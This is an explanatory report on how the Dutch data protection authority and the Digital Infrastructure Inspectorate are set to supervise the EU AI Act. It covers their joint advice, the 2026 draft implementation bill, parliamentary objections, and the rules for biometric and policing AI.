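# The Dutch Data Protection Authority and Digital Infrastructure Inspectorate as Supervisors of the EU AI Act

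## The two authorities and the roles the AI Act creates

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, bans a short list of AI practices, sets requirements for others and applies directly in every member state. Enforcement is mostly national, so each country has to appoint its own supervisors. In the Netherlands, the discussion has centred on the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the existing data protection authority, and the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI), the existing government inspectorate for telecoms, radio equipment and digital infrastructure. They jointly advised the government on who should supervise what, and a draft law of April 2026 would give both a coordinating role. In August 2026, *AP waarschuwt* (Monterie, 2026), an article on the Dutch IT news site Computable, still called the AP the "intended"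 supervisor of most high-risk AI systems.

### An independent authority and a ministry's inspectorate

Article 6 of the Dutch act that implements the GDPR, the EU's general data protection regulation, establishes the AP, according to the authority's governing rules (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). It is an independent administrative body with its own legal personality, and no minister can tell it whom to investigate or fine. *Een korte introductie van de AP* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2026), a factsheet for members of parliament, describes that independence as part of the fundamental right to data protection.

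The AP supervises everyone who handles personal data, from ministries and multinationals to householders with doorbell cameras. Besides the GDPR, it oversees the separate data rules for police and justice, and it has tasks under newer EU laws on digital services, data sharing and political advertising. It also reviews about 80 proposed laws a year. Security Management, a Dutch trade publication, reported that the AP received more than 13,500 complaints and tips in 2025, 75 per cent more than the year before. The AP says its compulsory work leaves too little capacity for investigations on its own initiative. A parliamentary committee of inquiry recommended a budget of at least €100 million a year and the lower house broadly agreed, but in January 2026 the AP was still waiting for the money.

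The RDI belongs to the Ministry of Economic Affairs, and a minister answers to parliament for its work. Until 1 January 2023 it was called Agentschap Telecom, as Computable noted at the time. Its expertise is technical, and its inspectors deal with radio spectrum, networks and whether equipment meets the requirements for sale.

That second kind of work is close to what the AI Act requires, because much of the Act's structure comes from product safety law, in which a supervisor checks a product against requirements and can order it off the market. But many of the harms at stake are discrimination and intrusions on privacy, and the AP is the authority with experience in those areas.

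### How the AP came to watch algorithms

The AP's involvement with algorithms predates the AI Act. On 15 December 2021 the parties forming a new Dutch government agreed to create an "algorithm supervisor" and reserved money for it at the AP. A year later the interior ministry's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2022) explained the plan to parliament. The state secretary cited the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, and recruitment algorithms that had excluded people.

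The ministry gave the AP no new powers for its new supervisory role. During 2022 it had consulted other supervisors, academics, companies and civil society groups. Many of the experts thought that no single body could supervise all algorithms, because the risk depends so heavily on where an organisation uses them. The financial markets authority already dealt with trading algorithms, and the health inspectorate with algorithms in care. There was also little support for a new complaints desk, because the Netherlands already had many. The ministry therefore left existing powers unchanged and asked the AP to identify risks that cut across sectors, improve cooperation between supervisors and work towards a shared explanation of the rules.

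The Directie Coördinatie Algoritmes, the AP's algorithm directorate, has had this job since January 2023. It looks beyond personal data and pays particular attention to discrimination, arbitrary treatment, transparency and manipulation, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Bouwen aan de waardengedreven inzet van AI-systemen* (2024). The directorate publishes a report on AI and algorithm risks in the Netherlands twice a year. It also meets other supervisors in a standing "Algorithm and AI Chamber", which met ten times between May 2023 and October 2024.

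The AP separates the work of signalling risks from that of punishing offences. In its mandate decision, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) gave the algorithm directorate only coordinating work. Other directorates handle complaints, demand information, enter business premises and write up findings under data protection law. Certain department heads may impose fines of up to €5,000, and the board decides on larger ones. If the algorithm directorate noticed that several municipalities relied on the same dubious fraud score, it could describe the pattern in its report and raise it with other supervisors, but a fine would require a separate investigation by another directorate and a breach of data protection law.

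Such fines can be large. In response to fears in parliament that the AP would be too weak for its new role, state secretary Alexandra van Huffelen cited the €2.75 million it had fined the tax authority for discriminatory use of benefit applicants' nationality, Computable reported. The example shows that the AP can punish misuse of algorithms, but the GDPR covers only an algorithm's processing of personal data.

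The directorate began with about 15 people and was expected to grow to several dozen. Its budget was €1 million in 2023, €2 million in 2024 and €3 million in 2025, and was to stay at €3.6 million from 2026. This money was not meant to pay for enforcing the AI Act, and the consultancy Privacy Company treated the future AI Act authority as a separate matter in *Scenario's algoritmetoezicht* (2022). The budget was too small even for the existing work, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens complained in its annual report for 2024 that it had too little capacity for guidance and supervision on algorithms and AI.

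### What the Act regulates

Most duties in the Act fall on either providers or deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current definitions. The extent of each party's duties depends on how the system is used.

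**Prohibited practices** are the uses of AI that Article 5 bans, such as manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities in harmful ways. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two bans. One covers AI that generates or manipulates realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks these bans by putting on the market a system that is intended to produce such material, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly does so and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks them only by using a system to produce such material.

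**Annex I** covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. The AI counts as high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside conformity assessment. The 2026 regulation narrowed this rule in the RDI's own field. AI no longer counts as high-risk if the assessment is required solely because of radio spectrum or interference risks and there is no danger to health or safety. The regulation also moved machinery to the part of the annex where sectoral law sets nearly all the requirements.

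Annex III lists eight areas in which AI systems are high-risk because of how they are used: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Providers of these systems must manage risks, document the system and allow for human oversight. A system in one of these areas is exempt if it poses no significant risk, but the provider must document that judgement and show it to national authorities on request.

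The **transparency duties** in Article 50 apply to certain systems whether or not they are high-risk. For instance, people should be able to tell that they are dealing with a chatbot, and providers of generative AI must mark its output as artificial.

### Who does what

A **market surveillance authority** is the supervisor with the strongest powers. It can demand documents, carry out inspections, order a provider to correct a system, and have the system withdrawn or recalled. A country may appoint several, each for its own field. One of them serves as the **central contact point** for the public, the European Commission and other member states.

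A **fundamental rights authority** enforces EU law other than the AI Act, such as equal treatment law, and Article 77 gives it access to information that the AI Act requires companies to keep. Since the 2026 amendments, it requests this information from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents from the provider or deployer if necessary. The fundamental rights authority keeps any powers it already had to approach a company directly. Its access under Article 77 does not allow it to order an AI system off the market.

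**Notified bodies** are testing and certification organisations, often private, that examine certain high-risk AI systems before sale. A **notifying authority** approves and monitors these organisations but does not examine the AI systems.

**Sector supervisor** is a looser term for an inspectorate that deals with AI under the laws of its own field, such as those on schools or health care. It becomes a market surveillance authority only if the national legislator appoints it.

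### One hiring tool, several supervisors

A Dutch municipality might buy software from a company to rank job applications. The AP gives recruitment as an example of high-risk AI. Once the Annex III rules apply, the market surveillance authority for employment could ask the company for its technical documentation and order it to fix a faulty ranking. Under present plans, that authority will probably be the AP.

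The applications contain personal data, so the AP could also act under the GDPR, without a new law. The software might satisfy every requirement of the AI Act while the municipality breaches the GDPR by keeping rejected applicants' files too long. Both laws can also apply to the same task. For example, the company may need data on ethnicity to find out whether the ranking disadvantages an ethnic minority. The amended Act allows this in exceptional cases, where synthetic or anonymised data would not work, and requires the company to delete the data once it has corrected the bias.

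A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination could go to the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the Dutch human rights institute, which rules on equal treatment complaints. The College fits the description of a fundamental rights authority and could get the relevant documents through the market surveillance authority. The Netherlands Labour Inspectorate would act as sector supervisor if the use of the tool involved a labour rule it enforces.

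Within Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve a notified body, so the company would probably carry out the conformity assessment itself, without a notified body reviewing the software. This makes supervision after the sale important.

Before using the hiring software, the municipality must also assess its effects on people's fundamental rights and report the result to the supervisor. According to Monterie, this duty applies to public bodies and companies that provide public services, such as transport or care, and to users of certain systems that assess people's financial risks. An ordinary private employer using the same software would not normally have this duty.

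If the seller had also developed the general-purpose AI model on which the tool runs, the kind behind a chatbot, supervision of the seller would move to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, under the amended Article 75. The same applies when one company makes the model and another in the same corporate group makes the system. The AI Office also has exclusive competence over AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The rule on general-purpose models has exceptions, among them Annex I products, critical infrastructure and certain systems that police, border authorities or financial institutions provide.

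The municipality would still be under Dutch supervision, because the AI Office supervises deployers only when they are also the provider or belong to the same group. If a Dutch market surveillance authority suspected the seller of an infringement, it could send a reasoned request through the central contact point. The AI Office would then have at most four months to announce whether it would act. This arrangement gives the contact point a role beyond forwarding messages, and it removes a potentially large group of providers from national supervision.

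### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

The European Union postponed the high-risk rules because both the technical standards and the national authorities were late. As early as October 2024, the AP doubted that three years would be enough to write the standards. The transparency duties kept their original starting date, as the law firm COBALT points out.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions |
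| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models; deadline for countries to appoint supervisors |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining provisions, including the transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new prohibitions; marking of output by generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III, originally due on 2 August 2026 |
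| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for Annex I, originally due on 2 August 2027 |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

High-risk systems already on the market when the rules for them take effect are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, and new copies of the same unchanged model are also exempt. A company could therefore keep selling an old hiring tool to private employers after December 2027 without meeting the new requirements. For systems intended for public authorities, such as the municipality, the exemption ends in August 2030. The exemption does not apply to the prohibitions.

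The postponement eased some of the pressure on the Netherlands, but not for the original bans, which had applied for a year and a half when the AP was still only the intended supervisor. The AP has meanwhile begun preparing organisations for the next deadline. In August 2026 it urged them to practise the fundamental rights assessment before it becomes mandatory in December 2027, and it opened a pilot in which participants could try the European reporting template and get feedback from the AP.

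## Their joint advice and the draft Dutch law

While the European Union was negotiating the AI Act, the Dutch ministries for economic affairs, digitalisation and legal protection asked the AP and the RDI how the Netherlands should organise its supervision. The AP took part as coordinating algorithm supervisor and the RDI as chair of an existing working group on AI supervision. They answered in three letters, dated 7 November 2023, 16 May 2024 and 7 November 2024. Monique Verdier, the AP's vice-chair, and Angeline van Dijk, the RDI's inspector-general, signed the third, AP en RDI's *3e advies toezichtsstructuur AI-verordening* (2024), which reprints the first two.

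Twenty other supervisors contributed to the advice, according to *Supervision of AI systems requires collaboration and must be arranged quickly*, the RDI's statement on the May 2024 letter. In workshops, they went through Annex III area by area and compared who already supervised what, and with which powers. The council of Dutch inspectorates and the Algorithm and AI Chamber approved each letter before the AP and the RDI sent it. The supervisors wanted to deal with the Act's complexity among themselves so that the organisations they supervise would not have to.

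### Why one authority for most of Annex III

In 2023 the supervisors saw two options for each area of Annex III. The nearest sector supervisor could become the market surveillance authority, so that the education inspectorate, for instance, would check AI for schools. Alternatively, one broad authority could cover many areas and draw on the sector supervisors' knowledge. By May 2024 they preferred the broad authority for most areas. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

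1. Market surveillance under the Act covers the whole supply chain: providers, importers, distributors and deployers.
2. Most sector supervisors have a mandate over the organisations that use AI in their field, but not over the companies that build it.
3. Extending every mandate would give each inspectorate new powers, new kinds of companies to supervise and a need for AI specialists, with the costs that brings.
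4. One broad authority should therefore do most of the work, together with the sector supervisors.

The point about the supply chain is hard to dispute because it follows from the Act and EU market surveillance law. A company that makes software for grading pupils may have no other connection with education. The education inspectorate can see what the software does in a classroom, but its mandate covers schools. The Act also concerns fundamental rights in general, including equal treatment, privacy and legal protection, while a sector supervisor typically deals with only a few.

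The claim about cost is weaker. AP en RDI gave no figures, and the AP would need much of the same expansion. The AP was not a market surveillance authority either, and the May 2024 letter acknowledged that product supervision works differently from data protection supervision. The argument therefore supports expanding one organisation instead of several, but does not by itself show that it should be the AP. The inspectorates that would otherwise have had to expand helped reach this conclusion. They knew best what they could manage, but also had reason to avoid a large unfunded task.

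The supervisors proposed the AP because its algorithm directorate had been tracking risks to fundamental rights across sectors, and because the AP already dealt with many IT suppliers and users of AI under data protection law. Aleid Wolfsen, then its chair, added that AI developers often sell to several sectors, so a single authority could keep an overview. The Act limits which authorities can be chosen for policing, migration and the courts.

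The supervisors recommended exceptions where a suitable authority already existed. The Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) and De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the central bank, would supervise AI in financial services. Financial institutions meet some of the Act's requirements by following existing financial rules, so splitting the supervision would be awkward. The RDI and the transport inspectorate would divide the supervision of AI in critical infrastructure.

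The supervisors also recommended that the AP oversee the prohibited practices, most of which are closely related to uses in Annex III. In November 2024 they made an exception for manipulation and exploitation by financial institutions, for which they recommended the AFM. They wanted the AP to supervise most of the transparency duties as well. Many chatbots and image generators fall outside the high-risk areas or belong to several at once, so dividing these duties by area would have left some systems without an obvious supervisor.

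### Products and the two coordinators

The supervisors recommended changing as little as possible for the products in Annex I, which five authorities already check. The food and consumer product safety authority would go on inspecting toys, with or without AI, and the health inspectorate would do the same for medical devices. A separate AI supervisor would have meant two authorities for one product, and the Act also makes the existing authorities the default.

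The boundaries between supervisors are still not always clear. The Labour Inspectorate supervises machines for professional use, but if the AI in such a machine failed and the machine produced unsafe food, the food authority would also have an interest. The AP and the RDI said they did not yet know whether the Labour Inspectorate or the food authority would be responsible. They wanted the RDI to take up cases that cross such boundaries and to help the other product authorities with difficult technical questions.

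This is also why the AP and RDI recommended two coordinators. The RDI would coordinate supervision of systems under Annex I, where the main concern is product safety, and the AP would do so for Annex III, where the main concern is fundamental rights. Neither would take over another authority's investigations. They would promote a consistent reading of the Act, share expertise and prepare the Dutch contribution to the AI Board, in which the member states work together. They would also coordinate the regulatory sandbox, in which supervisors advise developers on how to comply while they are still developing a system.

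The arrangement makes good use of each organisation's expertise, but its drawback is that the two coordinators must also work with each other. General-purpose AI, for example, can be used in both toys and hiring tools, and the advice left open whether the AP and the RDI would work on it jointly or divide the topics.

### A flawed system in nearly every secondary school

The final letter gives an example that shows a difficulty with this structure. In it, nearly all Dutch secondary schools use the same high-risk AI system to assess pupils' performance, and the system turns out not to meet the Act's requirements, for instance because it may discriminate. The market surveillance authority can instruct the producer to recall and repair the system, and can restrict its sale and use in the meantime. That protects pupils from unfair assessments, but it also leaves nearly every secondary school without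 its assessment tool at the same time.

Under the advice, the AP would make this decision, while the education inspectorate would have the best view of the consequences for schools. If the inspectorate had been the market surveillance authority, one organisation could have weighed both. The example therefore shows a drawback of the broad authority, even though the advice uses it to argue for cooperation.

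The AP and RDI proposed a legal basis for a cooperation agreement among all the supervisors involved. The supervisors would promise to announce planned interventions in time, consult each other and follow an agreed method for settling disagreements. In the school case, they might agree on a short repair period during which teachers check every assessment themselves. The AP and RDI did not choose a method for settling disagreements, partly because the supervisors have different legal positions.

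### Ten authorities in the draft law

The cabinet published its draft implementation act on 20 April 2026 for a six-week consultation. In an accompanying letter to parliament, the Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat (2026) proposed ten market surveillance authorities:

| Authority | What it would supervise |
|---|---|
| AP | Biometrics, education, employment, public benefits and services, emergency services, policing, migration and democratic processes; credit scoring and insurance pricing outside financial services; most prohibited practices and transparency duties |
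| RDI | Radio equipment; part of critical infrastructure, mainly digital and energy |
| Transport inspectorate (ILT) | Recreational craft and cableways; part of critical infrastructure, mainly road traffic and water |
| AFM | Credit scoring, insurance pricing, manipulation and transparency in the financial sector |
| DNB | Credit scoring and insurance pricing in the financial sector |
| Food and consumer product safety authority (NVWA) | Toys and gas appliances; machinery and protective equipment for consumers |
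| Labour Inspectorate (NLA) | Lifts, pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres; machinery and protective equipment for professionals |
| Health inspectorate (IGJ) | Medical devices, including those for laboratory diagnosis |
| Procurator-general at the Supreme Court | AI systems of most courts |
| Chair of the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State | AI systems of that division |

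The split of critical infrastructure in the table follows the advice, and a ministerial regulation would set the details. Some entries will have to change because the draft predates the European amendments of July 2026 and still treats machinery in the old way.

The bill's text, *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie* (2026), also differs from the letter in how it treats the financial sector. It gives DNB a role in the bans but not in the transparency duties, while the letter does the reverse.

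The bill would let inspectors from most of these authorities obtain an AI system under a false identity, for example by posing as a customer. With a judge's permission, they could enter a home without the resident's consent. The authorities could also order corrective measures, impose fines up to the Act's maximums and charge companies for the cost of supervision.

### Where the bill departs from the advice

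Security Management reported Wolfsen as saying that the cabinet had adopted the advice "almost entirely". The state secretary said "largely". Both descriptions are fair for the division of subjects, but the bill departs from the advice in three ways on who decides and how.

The advice had assigned supervision of AI in the administration of justice to the AP, while warning that it must not harm judicial independence. The bill instead gives this role to the two judicial office-holders in the table, without the power to impose fines or corrective measures. Someone who believes a court has breached the AI Act could ask the procurator-general to bring the matter before the Supreme Court, which would give a reasoned written decision. The complaint could not concern the content of a judgment. This keeps an outside regulator away from the courts, but enforcement would be much weaker than for a school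 or an employer. The chair of the Administrative Jurisdiction Division would also supervise their own division's systems.

A second change concerns the AP's internal organisation. In May 2024 the AP said it wanted its AI Act work to be separately recognisable alongside its data protection work. The bill would go further by making one board member other than the chair responsible for the AI Act. The board could take a decision under the Act only if that member voted for it. The AP would also have to separate the staff doing this work from its other staff, except for shared support services.

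The responsible member could thus block an AI Act decision but could not take one alone. That member could stop the rest of the board from ordering a recall of the school system, but a fine under data protection law would not need the member's consent. The separation gives AI supervision a clear point of contact and stops data protection concerns from automatically deciding product cases. But the two sides would still need each other's information, because the AP is also a fundamental rights authority, and it was chosen partly for its experience with data protection.

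The bill does not name the RDI. It gives the RDI's tasks to the Minister of Economic Affairs, including those of central contact point and coordinator alongside the AP. According to the letter, the RDI, which is part of the ministry, would carry them out. Article 6.2 would let the same minister, after consulting the justice minister, set policy rules for how the AP applies the chapters on the sandbox, cooperation and coordination. The minister would formally hold one coordinating role and could influence how the AP performs the other, while the AP would have no comparable power over the minister. The policy rules could not cover the AP's investigations and fines, or its work on high-risk AI in policing, migration and democratic processes.

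### Parliament's objections

Five parties in the lower house sent questions about the plan, which are collected in the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026). Several feared fragmentation. The VVD complained that the cabinet had explained how it divided the supervision but not why. D66, the CDA and JA21 asked how ten authorities would come to interpret the Act the same way.

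The cabinet argued in the state secretary's letter that organisations should keep dealing with supervisors they already know. Subjects without an obvious supervisor would go to the AP to limit fragmentation. This arrangement works well for a bank or a toy manufacturer but helps less when a company's product falls under several authorities. For those cases, the bill requires the market surveillance and notifying authorities to publish a cooperation protocol, with agreements on interpreting the Act's terms as uniformly as possible.

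JA21 asked who takes the lead when powers overlap, how the authorities would settle a dispute, and how the AP and the RDI could enforce coordination. The bill gives the AP and the RDI the task of coordinating but no power to bind the other authorities, and it contains no procedure for resolving disagreements. The protocol could still include such a procedure if the authorities agree on one.

Even the compulsory protocol might not help in the school example, because it covers only authorities with a formal role under the AI Act, which the education inspectorate would not have. A ministerial regulation could allow the inspectorate and the AP to exchange information, but the bill does not oblige them to make agreements, although the state secretary considered agreements with sector supervisors an obvious step. As it stands, the bill would let the AP order the recall without consulting the inspectorate,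 so it falls short of the broad legal basis requested in the advice.

The letter had mentioned either extra funds or reordering priorities within existing budgets. PRO thought it unrealistic to expect no extra costs from the new work, and the CDA asked how the AP could handle so broad a task. The concern has since grown because the AP's budget is due to fall by €3.1 million in 2027 (Monterie, 2026, *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht*).

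The cabinet had written in its letter that it accepted a late law so that the law could be designed carefully, and that some of the European deadlines would probably be postponed, as those for high-risk systems later were. The VVD and PRO asked whether the European Commission might take action against the Netherlands over the delay, a risk the cabinet had not discussed in the letter.

### The bill's status and enforcement in the meantime

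Each intended authority has to test whether it could carry out the law. The AFM found the bill essentially workable but wanted changes to capacity, data sharing and the division of tasks, according to Drimble's *Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening uitvoerbaar, maar aanpassingen nodig voor effectief toezicht* (2026). The Raad voor de rechtspraak (2026), the council for the judiciary, has also advised on the bill.

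After the consultation, the cabinet was to revise the text and send it to the Council of State, which advises on all bills. The bill could go to the lower house and then the senate only after that, and once the cabinet had found the money. By early December 2026 it does not appear to have reached the lower house, and the Council of State does not appear to have published an opinion. The draft left the date of entry into force blank. El Boujdaini and Kathmann's *Gewijzigde motie van het lid El Boujdaini c.s. over inventariseren wat nodig* (2026), a motion that members of parliament tabled on 17 November, concerns making an inventory of what supervision would require, which was still an open question.

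A company that uses a prohibited practice is already breaking the law, but the Dutch market surveillance authorities will get their formal task and powers only when the implementation act takes effect. Because the high-risk rules have been postponed, this enforcement gap for now concerns the bans and the transparency duties.

Other laws partly fill this enforcement gap. The AP can use its GDPR powers, which in its view also cover data processing that violates other fundamental rights, such as the right to non-discrimination. It could therefore already investigate the school system on that ground. The consumer authority can intervene when companies use algorithms to mislead consumers, and the RDI can check algorithms that affect the security of telecoms networks. The European Commission began its own enforcement on 2 August 2026 (Monterie, 2026, *Wat je moet weten van de AI Act en de nieuwe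 transparantie-eisen*), so the Dutch delay does not protect providers that fall under the AI Office.

Other laws still leave some gaps. A software company might build a chatbot on another firm's model and supply it to a municipality to answer questions about rubbish collection. If the chatbot does not make clear that it is a machine, the company is probably breaching the AI Act's transparency duties. The conversations may contain hardly any personal data, which would leave the AP little to investigate under the GDPR. Consumer law does not readily apply either, because the municipality is not selling anything. Until the implementation act takes effect, no Dutch authority can fine the company under the AI Act.

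## Supervising biometric and policing AI

The Dutch cabinet could choose the supervisor freely for most of Annex III, but not for policing. Article 74(8) of the AI Act, reproduced with the 2026 amendments in the European Commission's *Article 74*, limits the choice for AI in law enforcement, migration, border control, the courts and democratic processes, and for biometric systems that serve those purposes. Each country must appoint either its data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence.

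Those conditions come from the EU directive on data protection in policing and criminal justice. A supervisor must take no outside instructions and must have its own staff and budget. The Justice and Security Inspectorate, which already inspects the police, would have trouble meeting them because it belongs to the justice ministry, whose minister answers to parliament for the police. The cabinet could have set up a new body, but the AP already enforced the data rules for police and justice. In May 2024 AP en RDI therefore thought it the obvious candidate. (Their letter cites the rule as Article 63(5), its number in a draft of the Act.)

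Article 74(8) does not apply to face recognition in a shop or a football stadium. The advice recommended the AP for those uses for the same reasons as for schools and employers: its work on algorithms and its experience with data protection. It gave a further reason for the biometric bans, which is that they share concepts with the GDPR. A practical advantage is that the same authority would supervise a product whether a stadium or a police force bought it.

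### Banned or high-risk

Article 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) bans several biometric and policing practices, while similar practices are only high-risk and therefore legal under conditions. A company that breaches a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

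The Act bans the police from using live remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, in publicly accessible places, with exceptions for finding certain victims and missing people, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects of listed serious crimes. These exceptions apply only in countries whose national law authorises them. The Dutch draft implementation act does not appear to authorise them, and Conventus Law notes that the draft adds no national requirements of its own. Without such a law, the Dutch police may not use live identification, even in a kidnapping.

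Retrospective identification, in which the police search footage afterwards, is high-risk. The Act treats a short delay as live use, so that a force cannot avoid the ban by storing its footage for a minute. It requires a "significant" delay for retrospective use but does not specify a length. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) treat a delay as significant, roughly, if the person is likely to have left the place. This test works for a robbery last week, but much less well for a demonstration where people stay in one square all afternoon.

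The police may not use AI to predict that a person will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits. A system that flags a 19-year-old because of their address, family and debts would fall under the ban. If the system instead supported an officer's assessment that already rested on facts linked to a crime, such as a witness statement, it would be high-risk. Because the ban applies only to predictions based solely on profiles or traits, a supervisor would have to check whether the facts influence the score or a developer added them to get around the ban.

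According to the Commission's guidelines, the ban generally does not cover predictions about places. The Dutch police developed a tool for this, the Crime Anticipation System, and began introducing it nationally in 2017. It divided the map into squares of 125 by 125 metres and estimated where burglaries and other offences were likely. Such a system can still affect people unequally, because extra patrols in a neighbourhood find more offences there, and those offences enter the data used for the next prediction. The law enforcement entries in Annex III concern assessments of people, so a purely geographical system may not be high-risk either. If it uses no personal data, the AP would have very little to enforce.

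**Emotion recognition.** The Act bans inferring emotions from biometric data at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. In other settings, emotion recognition systems are high-risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, a call centre may not track its employees' emotions through their voices, but the ban does not cover tracking its customers' emotions. Likewise, a police commander could not use the technology to monitor officers' moods, but a detective could use it on a suspect in an interview if the system met the high-risk requirements and police data law allowed it.

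**Scraping faces.** Nobody may use AI to build or expand a face recognition database by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras. Under the guidelines, this ban does not cover searching for images of one particular person or collecting faces to train a model that generates fictitious people. Because the ban is worded to cover creating or expanding a database, a police force that only searched one built by somebody else would probably not breach it, though it could well breach data protection law.

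The guidelines help with such cases but are not binding. *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that each application of Article 5 needs its own assessment. The AP would have to make many of these judgements itself, subject to review by the courts.

### A face-matching system for the Dutch police

Suppose that in 2028, after the high-risk rules have taken effect, the Dutch police buy software that compares stills from security cameras with photographs in a police database. The company that sells it is the provider and the police are the deployer.

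The company must first show that the software meets the Act's requirements. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*, if it has applied European harmonised standards for those requirements, it can either assess the software itself or have an external body assess its quality management and technical documentation. If the standards do not exist, or the company has applied only part of them, and no approved alternative specifications fill the gap, the external assessment is compulsory.

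A company could choose any notified body to assess an ordinary biometric product. If the product is intended for the police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority must act as the notified body, and in the Netherlands that would be the AP. The AP would not necessarily examine every police system before use, because a company that follows the standards in full can avoid external assessment. Since the standards are late, the AP's role in assessment may be largest in the first years.

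The system must then go into the EU database of high-risk AI. Police systems go into a secure section that the AP can see but the public cannot. The European Commission's *Article 26* bars the police from using a system that they find is unregistered. They must also assess its effects on fundamental rights before first use and send the AP the results. The AP can then object early, but a journalist or defence lawyer could not look the system up.

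The AI Act requires authorisation for retrospective facial recognition searches aimed at a suspect or convicted person, but exempts the initial identification of a potential suspect based on verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. If a camera records the face of an unknown man robbing a jeweller, detectives would probably not need authorisation under the Act to run the image through the software, although this is the most obvious use of the system.

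Two weeks later the police have a name, but the man has disappeared. They want to search stored footage from railway stations for his face. This does require authorisation, either from a judicial authority or from an administrative authority whose binding decision a court can review. The police must request it beforehand or within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to the search. In countries that allow live identification, the limit for requesting authorisation in urgent cases is 24 hours, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

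The police may not arrest someone or take any other decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the biometric software's output. Two competent people must normally confirm an identification separately before the police act on it, although national law can waive this requirement for policing where it would be disproportionate.

The police must record each use in the police file, which the AP can request, and report on their use of the system every year. Both duties exclude sensitive operational data. The police may combine several deployments in one annual report. If a report gave only a total of 2,000 searches, the AP would learn little about how many produced a wrong name, so it would need to ask for individual files. The rules for live identification are stricter on this point. Under the European Commission's *Recital 36*, the market surveillance and data protection authorities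 should be notified of each use.

If the files suggested that the software misidentified dark-skinned women unusually often, the AP could investigate. The company would have to give it full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data, as far as its task required. The AP could demand the source code only if it needed the code to assess compliance and other tests had proved insufficient. It could then order the company to correct the software or take it off the market.

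All this applies to a newly purchased system, but the Dutch police have used a retrospective face-matching system called CATCH since 2016. If its design does not change significantly, it need not meet the Act's high-risk requirements until August 2030.

### The AP as assessor and supervisor

In the example, the AP might approve the software in March and receive a complaint about it in October. It would then be investigating a product it had certified itself. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explains that a notified body must be independent of the provider and operator of the system it assesses. The AP would be independent of the company and the police, but not of its own earlier judgement, and a finding against the software could embarrass it.

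The European legislator presumably accepted this conflict because the alternative also has drawbacks. A commercial testing company would have to handle sensitive police information and would depend on fees from the suppliers it assessed. The AP could reduce the conflict by keeping the people who certify a system away from any later investigation of it. The bill requires AI Act staff to be separate from the AP's other staff, but that does not separate certification from market surveillance, since both fall under the AI Act.

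The AP may have to decide whether the police can use a high-risk system that nobody has assessed yet. In an emergency involving public security or an imminent threat to life, the police may start using such a system and ask the market surveillance authority for permission during or shortly after use. If the authority refuses, they must stop using the system and discard the results.

The RDI has a less direct role in biometrics. The cabinet's April letter, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, 2026), proposes that the economic affairs minister be the notifying authority for biometric AI and that RDI officials do the work. If a Dutch laboratory wanted to test face recognition for stadiums, the RDI would check its competence. The laboratory would then examine the software, and the AP would supervise the product after sale.

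The bill excludes systems for the police, immigration and asylum authorities from the minister's role as notifying authority. This protects the AP's independence, since a minister would otherwise approve the body that assesses the government's own police systems. It also means the RDI would not check whether the AP has the technical skill to test face recognition, although such testing is new to the AP and closer to the RDI's expertise. The AP could ask the RDI for technical help and still make the decision itself.

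### The judge and the inspectorate

The AP and the RDI noted in May 2024 that the relationship between market surveillance and a judge's authorisation still needed attention. They did not settle it in their final advice.

The judge would decide whether detectives may search for this suspect in this footage, while the AP would examine whether the software works properly and whether the police follow the rules. These tasks overlap when something goes wrong. Suppose a judge authorises the station search and the AP then discovers that the software performs badly on low-quality video. Article 74(8) prohibits market surveillance from interfering with judicial authorities acting in their judicial capacity, so the AP could not annul the authorisation. It could still order restrictions on the software, which might make the authorised search impossible in practice.

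This seems sensible, because a judge who sees one request at a time has no good way to discover an error rate. But the judge needs to know about the AP's findings before approving the next search, and the AP needs to know if judges keep refusing requests from the same police unit. The Act does not set up a channel for the AP and Dutch judges to share this information.

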